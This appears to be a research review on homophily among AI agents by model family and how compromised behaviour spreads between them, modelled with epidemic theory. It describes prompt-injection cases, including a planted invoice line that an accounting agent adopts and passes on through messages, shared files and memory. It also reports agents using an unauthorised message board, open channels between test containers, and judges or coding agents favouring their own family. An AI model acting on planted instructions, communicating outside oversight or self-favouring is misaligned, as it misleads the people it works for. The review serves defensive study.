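# Assortative mixing by model family among AI agents, and its effect on the spread of compromised behaviour

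## How compromised behaviour can pass between AI agents

Assortative mixing, or homophily, is the tendency of similar individuals to have more contact with each other than the sizes of their groups would predict. Sociologists have documented it by age, religion and trade in friendships, marriages and workplaces. The same pattern could arise among AI agents, which are programs built on large language models to carry out work. Many agents share a model family, the group of models that one developer sells or releases together, and they may exchange work within that family more often than they would if partners were chosen at random.

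The pattern matters for security because agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another. An agent that has accepted a false instruction can pass it on with its work, and the next agent can do the same. Whether homophily makes such behaviour spread faster depends on how the behaviour travels and how speed is defined.

### Agents and the channels that join them

An agent is a language model running with instructions, tools and usually some memory. The tools let it search files, run programs, send email or pay bills. Information about its current job is held in its context window, the text that the model reads before each step. The operator's instructions, messages from other agents and the contents of web pages all enter that window as text, and language models cannot reliably tell an instruction from a passage that merely looks like one.

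Messages are the most obvious channel. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature, off by default, in which one session of the coding agent Claude Code leads a team of others. Each teammate has its own context window and a mailbox, and any teammate can write to any other by name. The lead writes an opening prompt for each teammate, which starts without the lead's conversation history and so lacks context that might have exposed a mistake in the prompt. As safeguards, the software tells the receiving agent that a message came from another agent and not from the user, and in one mode a classifier reviews each message before delivery.

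Compromised behaviour can spread between agents through shared files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines personal assistants with private memories and no direct link to each other. One assistant reads a tainted report and stores part of it in memory. When it later writes a document for its user, it copies in the stored material. The user sends the document to a colleague, whose assistant reads it. The spread stops if an assistant doesn't retain the material or doesn't reproduce it.

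Memory also connects an agent to its own later sessions. A Claude Code session starts with an empty context window, but according to Anthropic it then loads instruction files written by people and notes Claude wrote in earlier sessions. Teams share some of those instruction files, so a bad line in one can reach every agent that opens the project.

Some channels between agents exist by accident. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, audited public set-ups for testing agents, where each agent is supposed to work alone. In one set-up, two separate containers (walled-off software environments) shared a default network, and the researchers passed three freshly generated markers from one to the other. The same kind of transfer failed in another set-up, which gave each container its own network. No language model took part in the probe, so it shows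 that the channel was open but not that agents used it. Agents have communicated without authorisation elsewhere. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, which counted roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents used. How the agents first converged on that board remains unclear.

### One case, from exposure to reset

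In a hypothetical example, an accounting firm runs a dozen agents. Someone plants a false claim in the small print of a supplier's invoice that invoices from this supplier need no second approval. When the intake agent opens the invoice, the text enters its context window. This stage is exposure, and it has not yet caused any harm.

The next step is adoption, which may fail. The intake agent could check the supplier register, find no exemption and ignore the line. In this case, it enters the invoice as approved without checking the register and records the exemption in its notes. From then on its behaviour is compromised, meaning that it acts on a planted input against the wishes of the people it works for.

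The next stage is onward transmission. The intake agent hands the payment to a payments agent and tells it that this supplier is exempt. It also adds the exemption to the firm's shared procedures file, which four more agents read that afternoon. The payments agent accepts the claim because it comes from a colleague that has already done half the job. One of the four agents that read the file also accepts the claim and repeats it in a message of its own. The other three check the register and carry on as before.

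In the evening an accountant notices the payment, deletes the line from the procedures file and restarts every agent, but overlooks the intake agent's private notes, which still hold the exemption. The agent reads them on starting and adopts the false rule again within a minute. The accountant then clears the notes as well, and the agent is now clean. But if the same invoice arrives the next day, the agent is as likely to be misled by it as it was the first time.

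### Two models of an outbreak

Epidemiologists describe this kind of process by sorting a population into compartments. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) sets out the two basic models. In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, an individual catches the disease and then becomes permanently immune or dies, which has the same effect on transmission. An SIR outbreak always ends because it runs out of people to infect. In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, recovery brings no immunity. Individuals can catch the disease again, so the infection can persist indefinitely at a roughly steady level, called the endemic state.

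Agents often fit SIS better because they can be reset. People who recover from measles keep their antibodies, but an agent that restarts keeps only what its files contain. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Wu and colleagues therefore treat each active session as the unit that can be infected, and let a session become susceptible again after a reset. They also add a compartment for sessions that have met the bad content but not yet acted on it. The AI model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same, so the AI model itself does not become resistant.

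Other researchers have also used the SIS model. In *AgentWorm* (2026), each compromised agent has a fixed chance of being cleaned up per cycle, after which it can be compromised again. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) applied SIS to 46,872 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They modelled each community as a unit that became active when an agent there mentioned a capability, such as a trading tool, and susceptible again when the mentions stopped. They chose SIS because communities moved back and forth between these states. However, they tracked mentions rather than compromised behaviour, and their formula gives a reproduction number above 1 whenever any agent mentions a capability, as they point out. Their data therefore do not demonstrate an epidemic on Moltbook.

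SIS is a starting assumption, and it can fail because agents can become immune or fail to recover. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely resistant to self-spreading ideas. An agent that gains such a warning after its first lapse behaves more like a recovered patient in SIR. A reset that misses the memory files does not bring recovery, as the accountant found. Resets are also a design choice. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that engineers added them to one system because the model used at the time tended to end its work too early as its context filled.

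### Fan-out, adoption and the reproduction number

Two quantities settle whether compromised behaviour grows in a uniform population, one in which every agent is alike and meets the others at random. Fan-out, written d, is the average number of agents that one compromised agent contacts before someone corrects or resets it. The adoption probability, q, is the chance that a contacted agent takes up the behaviour and passes it on. Their product is the reproduction number:

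R = d × q

R is the average number of other agents that one compromised agent compromises early in an outbreak, when nearly all the others are still uncompromised. If each compromised agent at the accounting firm contacts five others on average (d = 5) and three in ten contacts compromise the other agent (q = 0.3), then R = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. In a large enough population, one case then leads to an average of 1.5 new cases in the first round, 2.25 in the second, about 3.4 in the third and nearly 58 in the tenth. If better checking cuts q to 0.15, R falls to 0.75 and each round is smaller on average than the last. The expected total, including the first agent, is then 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents.

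The dividing line, R = 1, is the epidemic threshold. Papadopoulos and colleagues state the same condition in terms of contacts. An idea tends to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/q others, or about 3.3 when q = 0.3.

Above the threshold, a large outbreak is possible but not certain. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues stress that chance can extinguish an infection while there are still few cases. If each compromised agent contacts exactly five others and each contact succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the first agent has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of compromising nobody. The outbreak can also die out after some spread, which brings the total chance of extinction to about 32 per cent, even though R is 1.5.

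Fan-out counts an agent's contacts over the whole period before correction, so slow clean-up increases it. *AgentWorm* assumes five contacts per cycle and a 5 per cent chance of clean-up per cycle. A compromised agent then lasts 20 cycles on average and makes about 100 contacts, so even a small q would put R above 1. Published values of R are comparable only if they all count new cases per cycle or all count them per compromised agent. *AgentWorm* gives both, and for the most resistant model it covers, R is 2 per cycle and about 21 per compromised agent.

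*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates technical links, such as shared credentials, from links over which a compromised agent asks another to act and makes the request look authorised. If the links are independent, each type adds its number of contacts times its chance of success to R. For example, four technical links with a 0.2 chance of success each add 0.8, and fourteen opportunities to persuade with a 0.05 chance each add 0.7. The total is 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1 needed to sustain an outbreak, although neither channel reaches that threshold alone.

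When agents belong to different families, the number of contacts, d, and the chance of adoption, q, may both depend on which family is contacting which, so a single value of each no longer describes the population. A table of values, called the next-generation matrix, then replaces the simple product.

### Four questions about speed

"Does homophily speed the spread?" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one need not carry over to the others.

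One question is whether homophily lets an outbreak start. Jackson and López-Pintado (2011), in *Diffusion and Contagion in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents and Homophily*, study this for human societies. They start with an arbitrarily small share of adopters and work out the conditions under which the behaviour spreads and persists in the population. Their analysis covers whether the behaviour takes hold, but not how fast it spreads or how often first cases occur. The frequency of first cases doesn't depend on the reproduction number, R. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming compromised spontaneously at each decision, a fleet that makes 100,000 independent decisions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one first case.

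A security team watching an outbreak is more likely to mean its growth rate when it talks about spread, and R alone does not determine that rate. If β is the rate at which one compromised agent compromises others at the start, and μ is the rate of correction, then R = β/μ, while the number of compromised agents grows in proportion to e^((β − μ)t). For example, two outbreaks could both have R = 1.5, with compromised agents lasting a day on average before correction in the first and an hour in the second. The first would double about every 33 hours and the second about every 83 minutes.

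Some operators are most concerned with when compromised behaviour first reaches another model family. A bank, for example, might run its customer-service agents on one developer's models and its payment agents on another's. If the behaviour starts among the customer-service agents, the bank will want to know when it will reach the payment agents, which cannot be determined from a doubling time for the whole population.

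The final measure is how many agents the outbreak eventually reaches. In SIR this is the final size, the share z of the population compromised at some point during the outbreak. In a large uniform population that starts with very few cases, an agent escapes with probability e^(−Rz), so an outbreak that takes off satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). For R = 1.5 that gives 58 per cent. In SIS the outbreak may never end, so the natural measure is the share compromised at any one moment. This share levels off when each compromised agent compromises one other on average before it recovers. At that point R × (1 − share) = 1, which gives a share of one third for R = 1.5. The agents in that third change over time, and over a long enough period nearly all agents may have been compromised.

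An outbreak's speed does not determine its final size. One outbreak can double every hour and stop at fifty agents, while another doubles every week and reaches thousands. The effect of homophily on speed also depends on how the behaviour spreads. In *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, Golub and Jackson (2008) found that homophily made no difference to messages that travel by the shortest path, but substantially slowed agreement in groups whose members repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. Neither process includes agents that refuse or people who clean up after a compromise, so neither result settles how homophily affects the spread of compromised behaviour.

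A fair test of homophily's effect has to hold the amount of contact fixed. It can compare two populations with the same agents, families, fan-out and adoption probabilities for each pairing of families. Agents choose partners at random in the first population and favour their own family in the second, where each additional contact inside a family replaces one outside it. If the second population also had more contact overall, that alone might explain a faster outbreak there.

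## What counts as the same model family

Such a test needs a rule for deciding which agents belong to the same family. Researchers often group models by developer, as *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) does for 41 models. Members of such a family typically share a pre-training method, but they differ in size, and only some have been trained to follow instructions.

A model's name is an imperfect guide to its lineage, meaning its descent from shared weights through fine-tuning, distillation or successive releases. Developers usually build a model in two stages. They first pre-train a base model on a huge body of text, then use post-training to shape how it answers and what it refuses. The mix of data and methods used in post-training is called the post-training recipe. A developer can use different recipes for different models, and can build on the same base model as a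 rival.

### Five relations between models

Agents with identical weights run the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools, memory and the randomness in how the model picks words. A planted message that misleads one has a good chance of misleading the others.

Models fine-tuned differently from the same base share its pre-training. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download and modify it), is the base of Meta's Instruct version and of the Tülu 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI. Weaknesses from pre-training may survive in all of these models, but their refusal habits may differ because those come largely from post-training.

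Models of different sizes in one release, such as the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, have different weights. They usually learn from much the same data with similar training methods, so a gap in the safety training of one could recur in the other.

When a developer releases a new model, outsiders often cannot tell whether it started from the previous model's weights. The developer may reuse data and safety rules, but it also has reason to fix known faults. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that two sizes of Llama 2 had similar weaknesses, but that a Llama 3 model was more vulnerable.

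In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher belongs to another developer, the two may share no weights, but the student can still pick up some of the teacher's behaviours and possibly some of its weaknesses.

| Relation | Weights | Training data | Post-training recipe | Refusal habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Same | Same | Same | Same, unless instructions change them |
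| Shared base, different fine-tuning | Same starting point | Same in pre-training only | Different | Often different |
| Different sizes in one release | Different | Mostly the same | Usually similar | Usually similar |
| Successive releases by one developer | Often unknown | Overlapping | Revised | Revised |
| Distilled from another developer's outputs | Usually different | Student's data include teacher's outputs | Different | Sometimes partly copied |

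### Hard cases

Foundation-Sec is a separately branded cybersecurity model descended from Llama-3.1-8B. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compared how Foundation-Sec and Meta's Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B process suspicious commands in PowerShell, a scripting language. Both models relied on the same component early in the network and combined the information at the same later layer. Fine-tuning changed how heavily Foundation-Sec weighted the parts of this route but did not create a new one. A flaw in the inherited route could therefore affect both models.

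Researchers can often detect this kind of descent. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compared models' weights and separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from unrelated models without error on their benchmarks. Their score grouped distilled students with the unrelated models, because distillation copies behaviour and not weights. For models whose weights are secret, *Stemma* (2026) tests for fine-grained patterns of decisions that derived models often inherit. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) defines provenance as descent through lighter changes such as fine-tuning or compression. Under that definition, Foundation-Sec would be a relative of Llama regardless of its name.

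A distilled model could be placed in the family of the model it started from or that of the teacher whose outputs it was trained on. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training a Llama model on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the distilled model's word choices with those of 33 possible relatives, and the two closest were the Instruct and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B. It found no clear trace of R1 in the group of models distilled from it. By this measure, R1-Distill-Llama-8B belongs to the Llama family, although it carries DeepSeek's name.

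Other tests do find the teacher's influence. *Imprinting* (2026) studied students that learned from a teacher's correct answers to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions. When an operational goal conflicted with human welfare in a later task, the student of a harm-accepting teacher accepted the risk to people, while the student of a harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option. Refusal habits can also pass from one developer's model to another's, at least when researchers try to transfer them. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled the safety behaviour of a small model, SafeLM-1.7B, into two Llama students. After further fine-tuning, which tends to erode safety, attacks on the students succeeded about 12 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the methods compared.

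Rare behaviours transfer less easily. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teacher models had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time. Student models inherited little of this behaviour when they learned only from the teacher's text, but could inherit much more when they learned from its full word probabilities. A developer that copies a rival's model through a public service usually sees only text, so it is more likely to copy the model's general tendencies than an obscure flaw.

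Models that share a family name can behave quite differently. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models the same evidence on 300 claims. A 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly, largely because it abstained far more often. How readily an agent abstains could affect whether it accepts another agent's false claim.

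The last case is two agents that run the same model in different frameworks, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and permissions. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran models through 128 tasks, each with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, message or similar material. Attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7 per cent of runs in the framework OpenClaw, 23.8 per cent in Hermes and 12.6 per cent in Nanobot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about as vulnerable as GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, at 54.0 per cent, but far more vulnerable in Hermes, at 65.4 per cent.

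Agents with identical weights still tend to make similar ordinary mistakes when their frameworks differ. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of successive requests. When the same model ran in a different framework, 67 to 90 per cent of chains got the same pass-or-fail verdict, depending on the comparison. In 139 of the 264 cases where both versions failed, they first went wrong at the same request. Despite these similarities, the adoption probability, q, is a property of the model and its framework together.

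### Recipe against family label

*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of the family label. The researchers generated 940,000 short exchanges among 11 open-weight models that carry the names Qwen, Llama, Gemma or DeepSeek. In each exchange, one model replied to a post from Moltbook, and a second model replied to both the post and the first reply. The researchers reused the same 10,000 posts across pairs of models, so they could change the partner and keep the topic. They mainly measured hedging, which they detected from phrases such as "perhaps" and "it seems".

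A further 1.6 million exchanges came from four models that all descend from Llama-3.1-8B but have different training recipes. R1-Distill-Llama hedged in 34 per cent of its replies to a copy of itself but only 16 per cent of its replies to a Tülu model. This 18-percentage-point gap was larger than any hedging gap between families in a comparison of four similarly sized models, each from a different family.

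The result depends heavily on that one distilled model. Zhang and colleagues measured how much style varied within three-model panels, on a scale where 0 means identical. A panel of Llama, Qwen and Gemma scored 0.034, and a panel of three Llama recipes that included R1-Distill-Llama scored 0.251. When they replaced R1-Distill-Llama with a second Tülu model, the Llama panel's score fell to 0.005. Family can thus matter more than ordinary differences in recipe but much less than training on a reasoning model's outputs.

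The phrase detector's reliability also varied. It agreed well with a language-model judge on the four-family comparison (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only fairly well on the Llama models (0.38). In a repeat with Qwen models, the distilled student's hedging barely varied with its partner, though the detector worked poorly there. A smaller test on OpenAI's models found hedging gaps of 6 to 7 points between GPT-4o and o3-mini, which share a brand. The study gives good reason to record the recipe alongside the family, but it does not measure whether either one predicts susceptibility to a planted instruction, because how often a model hedges may not indicate how easily it is misled.

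### Do relatives make the same mistakes?

If related models share weaknesses, they should tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this on two public leaderboards and a set of job applications. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

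Shared origins explained part of this. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement and having the same base architecture added 7.6. Accuracy often had a larger effect. On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Grouping models by name can also miss close matches. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them.

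Later studies disagree about how much family adds. Among 17 models that process both images and text, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found no distinguishable family effect when 15 open-weight models estimated hard-to-know quantities, but a set that small contains few same-family pairs, so the study could have missed a modest effect. It did find a clear gap between identical weights and different ones, with errors correlating at 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models.

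A checker from a different family may therefore add little independence. In the fact-checking experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues also had one model audit evidence that others had proposed. Conclusions that passed the audit were correct 77 to 81 per cent of the time. Using an auditor from another family made them neither more reliable nor more independent of a single model's verdict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

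Researchers can also measure similarity between models without relying on names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) took answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and tested how well pairs of answers compressed together, to detect shared structure in the text. Pairs of models with less shared structure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22). All these studies used questions with known answers, and two models that agree on a wrong answer will not necessarily both accept the same false instruction from another agent.

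### Are relatives alike inside?

Models could behave similarly because their internal workings are similar. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* using probes, simple classifiers that predict something about a model's behaviour from its internal activity. A probe built for one model normally fails on another because each model arranges its activity differently. The researchers therefore described each example by its distance from a common set of reference examples, and applied a probe from one model unchanged to another.

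The researchers compared six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen lines, using probes that predict whether a response is unsafe. They scored each probe by AUROC, the percentage chance that it ranks a random unsafe response above a random safe one, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Probes scored 84.9 when transferred within a family and 80.8 when transferred across families. The 4.1-point difference had a standard error of 1.6, and few of the pairs were in the same family. The advantage disappeared when the researchers grouped Llama with Mistral and compared that group with Qwen. The model used to build the probe mattered far more, with average scores ranging from 66.4 for Mistral-7B to 87.6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

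On a general-knowledge test, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 94.8 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, close to the 96.0 of a probe made for the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. Most of what these probes detect seems to be common to capable models, so a family boundary is a weak barrier at this level too.

### Recognising a family from its text

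Agents could also sort themselves by family if they recognised each other's writing, even when nobody told them which model had written a message. Text does carry clues to the model that wrote it. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, had five models play characters on a simulated social network. They could identify the model behind a text from word-level features with 92 per cent accuracy, but the character with only 33 per cent. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports 80.4 per cent accuracy in identifying the family from a single text, and 49.6 per cent for the exact model. Models within a family are harder to tell apart, but they still differ. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing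 would give 25 per cent.

These results come from classifiers that researchers trained for the purpose. Language models vary widely in their ability to identify model families. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether models could name the family behind anonymised political analyses. Without special training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.4 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B about 24 per cent, where chance was 20 per cent. Claude identified 79 per cent of its own texts but only 44 per cent of Mistral's. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) also found that models identify their own family best. The GPT models were a partial exception, since other models could often identify them, probably because so much GPT text appears in those models' training data.

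Studies disagree on whether models can recognise their own writing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies that found self-recognition above chance and one that found consistent failure across ten models. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), only seven of 25 models recognised their own messages. But a model may respond to familiar text without being able to name its source. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models became more certain of their next words after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when both wrote as a pirate or a scientist. This could lead to favouritism, though the finding is not evidence that it does.

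### Which relation to test

A test of whether compromised behaviour passes more easily between related models should start with agents that have identical weights, because the experimenter knows exactly what they share and the evidence for shared errors is strongest. The natural comparison is with models from different developers that have no known common base or teacher. Both groups need the same framework, instructions and tools, because Bai and colleagues' results show that changing the framework alone can more than quadruple the rate of successful attacks. The models should also be of similar ability, since capable models share many errors whatever their origin.

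Experiments should then use separate conditions for models with a shared base, different sizes in one release, successive releases, and distilled students. If the adoption probability rises only when agents have identical weights, a company that uses three different models from one developer faces less risk from contact among them than it might expect from having a single supplier. If the probability also rises when models share a base, buying from two vendors may offer little protection when both fine-tuned the same open-weight model.

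Contact between agents may depend on who developed them rather than on whether they share weaknesses, because a company that buys from one developer will connect that developer's models to each other. Records of real deployments should therefore list each agent's exact model version, along with its base, recipe and framework where known. Analysts can group versions into families later, but they cannot recover the versions from a record that lists only the brand.

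## Do agents route work to their own family?

If four in five agents run on one developer's models, most of their contact will stay within that family even when they pick partners at random. Only same-family contact beyond that level counts as homophily. To measure it, an analyst has to know which agents each agent contacted and which others it could have contacted.

### Two measures of homophily

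The Coleman index, named after the sociologist James Coleman, covers one family at a time. If a family makes up a share w of the population, and a share s of its agents' contacts go to the same family, then

h = (s − w) / (1 − w)

The numerator is the excess of within-family contact over random mixing, and the denominator is the largest excess possible. The index is 0 when agents choose partners at random and 1 when every contact is within the family. It is negative when agents contact their own family less often than they would by chance.

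The assortativity coefficient, which the physicist Mark Newman introduced, gives a single figure for a whole network. Let e be the share of all contacts that stay within a family, and let c be the share that would do so if senders and receivers were as active as before but paired up at random. Then

r = (e − c) / (1 − c)

To find c, the analyst multiplies the share of contacts that each family sends by the share it receives, and adds up the results.

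Suppose that family A has 80 agents, family B has 20, and each agent makes ten contacts. The 1,000 contacts could fall in several ways:

| Pattern | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Same-family share | h for A | h for B | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random partners | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 | 68% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each family favours itself | 720 | 80 | 80 | 120 | 84% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
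| Both families favour A | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 74% | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0 |

When each family favours itself, A keeps 90 per cent of its contacts within the family and B keeps 60 per cent, but both have an index of 0.5: (0.9 − 0.8)/0.2 for A and (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 for B. For the whole network, e is 0.84 and c is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so r = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

With random partners, 80 per cent of A's contacts are still within its own family. This is higher than B's 60 per cent in the second row, even though B shows a good deal of homophily and A, with random partners, shows none. A raw percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the family's size.

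In the last row, agents in both families prefer A, perhaps because its models are stronger. A's index is again 0.5, but B's is negative and r is 0. An analyst who checks only the popular family can therefore mistake its popularity for homophily.

In small teams, the share of within-family contact expected by chance is noticeably lower than the family's share of the team, because an agent does not send work to itself. In a team of nine with three agents from each of three families, each agent has eight possible partners, two of them from its own family. Random choice would therefore keep 25 per cent of contact within the family, rather than 33 per cent.

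### Contact fixed by design

A lot of same-family contact happens without any agent choosing it. A company may buy all its models from one supplier, or use a product whose agents can only start helpers from their own model family. In a Claude Code team, for instance, a Claude session assigns work to other Claude sessions.

The Coleman index is undefined inside such a team, because there is no other family to contact and the formula divides by zero. Across a wider population it can be high. Suppose two firms have 50 agents each, one running entirely on family A and the other on family B. If 90 per cent of contacts stay inside each firm, then h = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8 for both families, even though no agent picked a partner by family. The value of h therefore depends on which agents the analyst includes in the population.

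The pool of candidates can also determine whether a team comes from a single family. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, compared nine methods of choosing four models to work as a team. One of their two pools consisted of ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained further on different data, so even a method designed to choose the most diverse team could only return four versions of the same model.

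### Why agents might choose relatives

Agents that can choose their partners may favour their own family. The argument for this assumes that models overrate their own work and that of models in their family, that they can recognise those models from their writing or a label, that an agent will choose the partner whose work it rates highest, and that the software assigning tasks will allow that choice. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

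The best-supported step is that agents rate their own family's work favourably. Developers often use language models as judges of other models' answers, and researchers have looked for bias in the grades. *Preference Leakage* (2025) breaks this bias down by lineage. In its experiments, one model writes the training data for a student model, and a judge then grades the student's answers. The preference leakage score measures how much the judge favours the student connected with it.

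| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One inherits from the other, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges favoured answers written by student models, which had acquired the judges' preferences through their training data. The preference score falls steeply as the relation between judge and student becomes more distant, and a shared family name adds little by itself. If agents chose partners on this basis, they would favour copies of themselves and models trained on their outputs much more than other models from the same developer.

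Other studies find smaller or less consistent effects. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, that two older Claude models barely did so, and that Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also tended to give higher scores to other models in their families. The self-bias was about as large as a 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change which model ranked higher only when their scores were close.

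*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle child-safety risks, found the same tendency in newer models. Its judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were modestly less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable, after adjustment for how strict each judge was and how well each model performed.

Without that adjustment, a judge that prefers its relatives may be right that they are better. The bias also shrinks when judges have an answer key. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), judges compared short answers with a known correct one, and they showed little favouritism towards themselves and even less towards sibling models. Agents that can check a partner's work, for example by running its code, may also be less biased.

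Judges may favour models from their own family because they give higher marks to wording they find predictable, and related models tend to produce such wording. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) was designed to test this. It measures how probable each response is under each judge model and checks how much of the family effect remains after controlling for this. If familiarity is the cause, a judge could favour its family without knowing which model wrote the text, but it would have to see the text. An agent choosing a partner may see only a name and a short description.

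### Coding agents and their suppliers

The same model can also show different preferences when it grades work and when it chooses. *The Quiet Bundling*, an experiment published in the newsletter Free Systems, tested the coding agents Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers showed them 25 pieces of Python code and attributed each at random to Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Neither agent gave meaningfully better grades to code attributed to its own company, and both gave slightly better grades to code attributed to a human.

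The agents' choices were much less impartial. The researchers gave them unfinished programs that needed to call a language model and let them choose the supplier. Claude used Anthropic's software kit in more than 80 per cent of runs, and Codex used OpenAI's in nearly all. Each agent favoured its own developer, so the general popularity of one supplier cannot explain the result. When the researchers asked for an evaluation system and let the agents use any model as judge, both almost always chose themselves.

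Most of Claude's preference for Anthropic came from the software around the model. When the researchers ran Opus 4.6 again without Claude Code, it chose Anthropic's kit in only 22 per cent of runs. They also gave it a choice of two suppliers, with a made-up claim that OpenAI's kit was better. Claude still chose Anthropic 88 per cent of the time inside Claude Code, but only 16 per cent outside it. If each supplier counts as half the population, h is 0.76 inside Claude Code and −0.68 outside it, for the same weights.

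The probable cause is a list of skills that Claude Code loads when it starts. One entry describes when to use Anthropic's kit, and the model cited it when reasoning about its choice. The entry had much the same effect as an instruction to prefer Anthropic, though it doesn't contain one. The judging task followed the same pattern. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Opus 4.6 chose itself as the judge in 92 per cent of runs inside Claude Code and 7 per cent outside it. Codex was easier to persuade and mostly switched when told that the other supplier was better.

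Choosing a model supplier for a program differs slightly from choosing another agent to work with, but it may matter more in the long run. A program that Claude has written to call Claude will do so every time it runs, so a single choice makes that contact a fixed part of the program.

### Choosing partners with and without labels

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether agents choose partners by model family. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five open-weight families, including Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron. The groups had to elect a leader in one game and agree on members to remove in another. Every round, each agent voted and sent its vote, with a message, to two peers of its choice. The rules did not reward agents for supporting their own family.

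The researchers turned each run into a network. Two agents had a strong link if one often messaged the other and the recipient then voted the same way. An algorithm divided the network into clusters, and the researchers scored how well the clusters matched the model families, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Election game | Removal game |
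|---|---|---|---|
| No family labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False labels | The false labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

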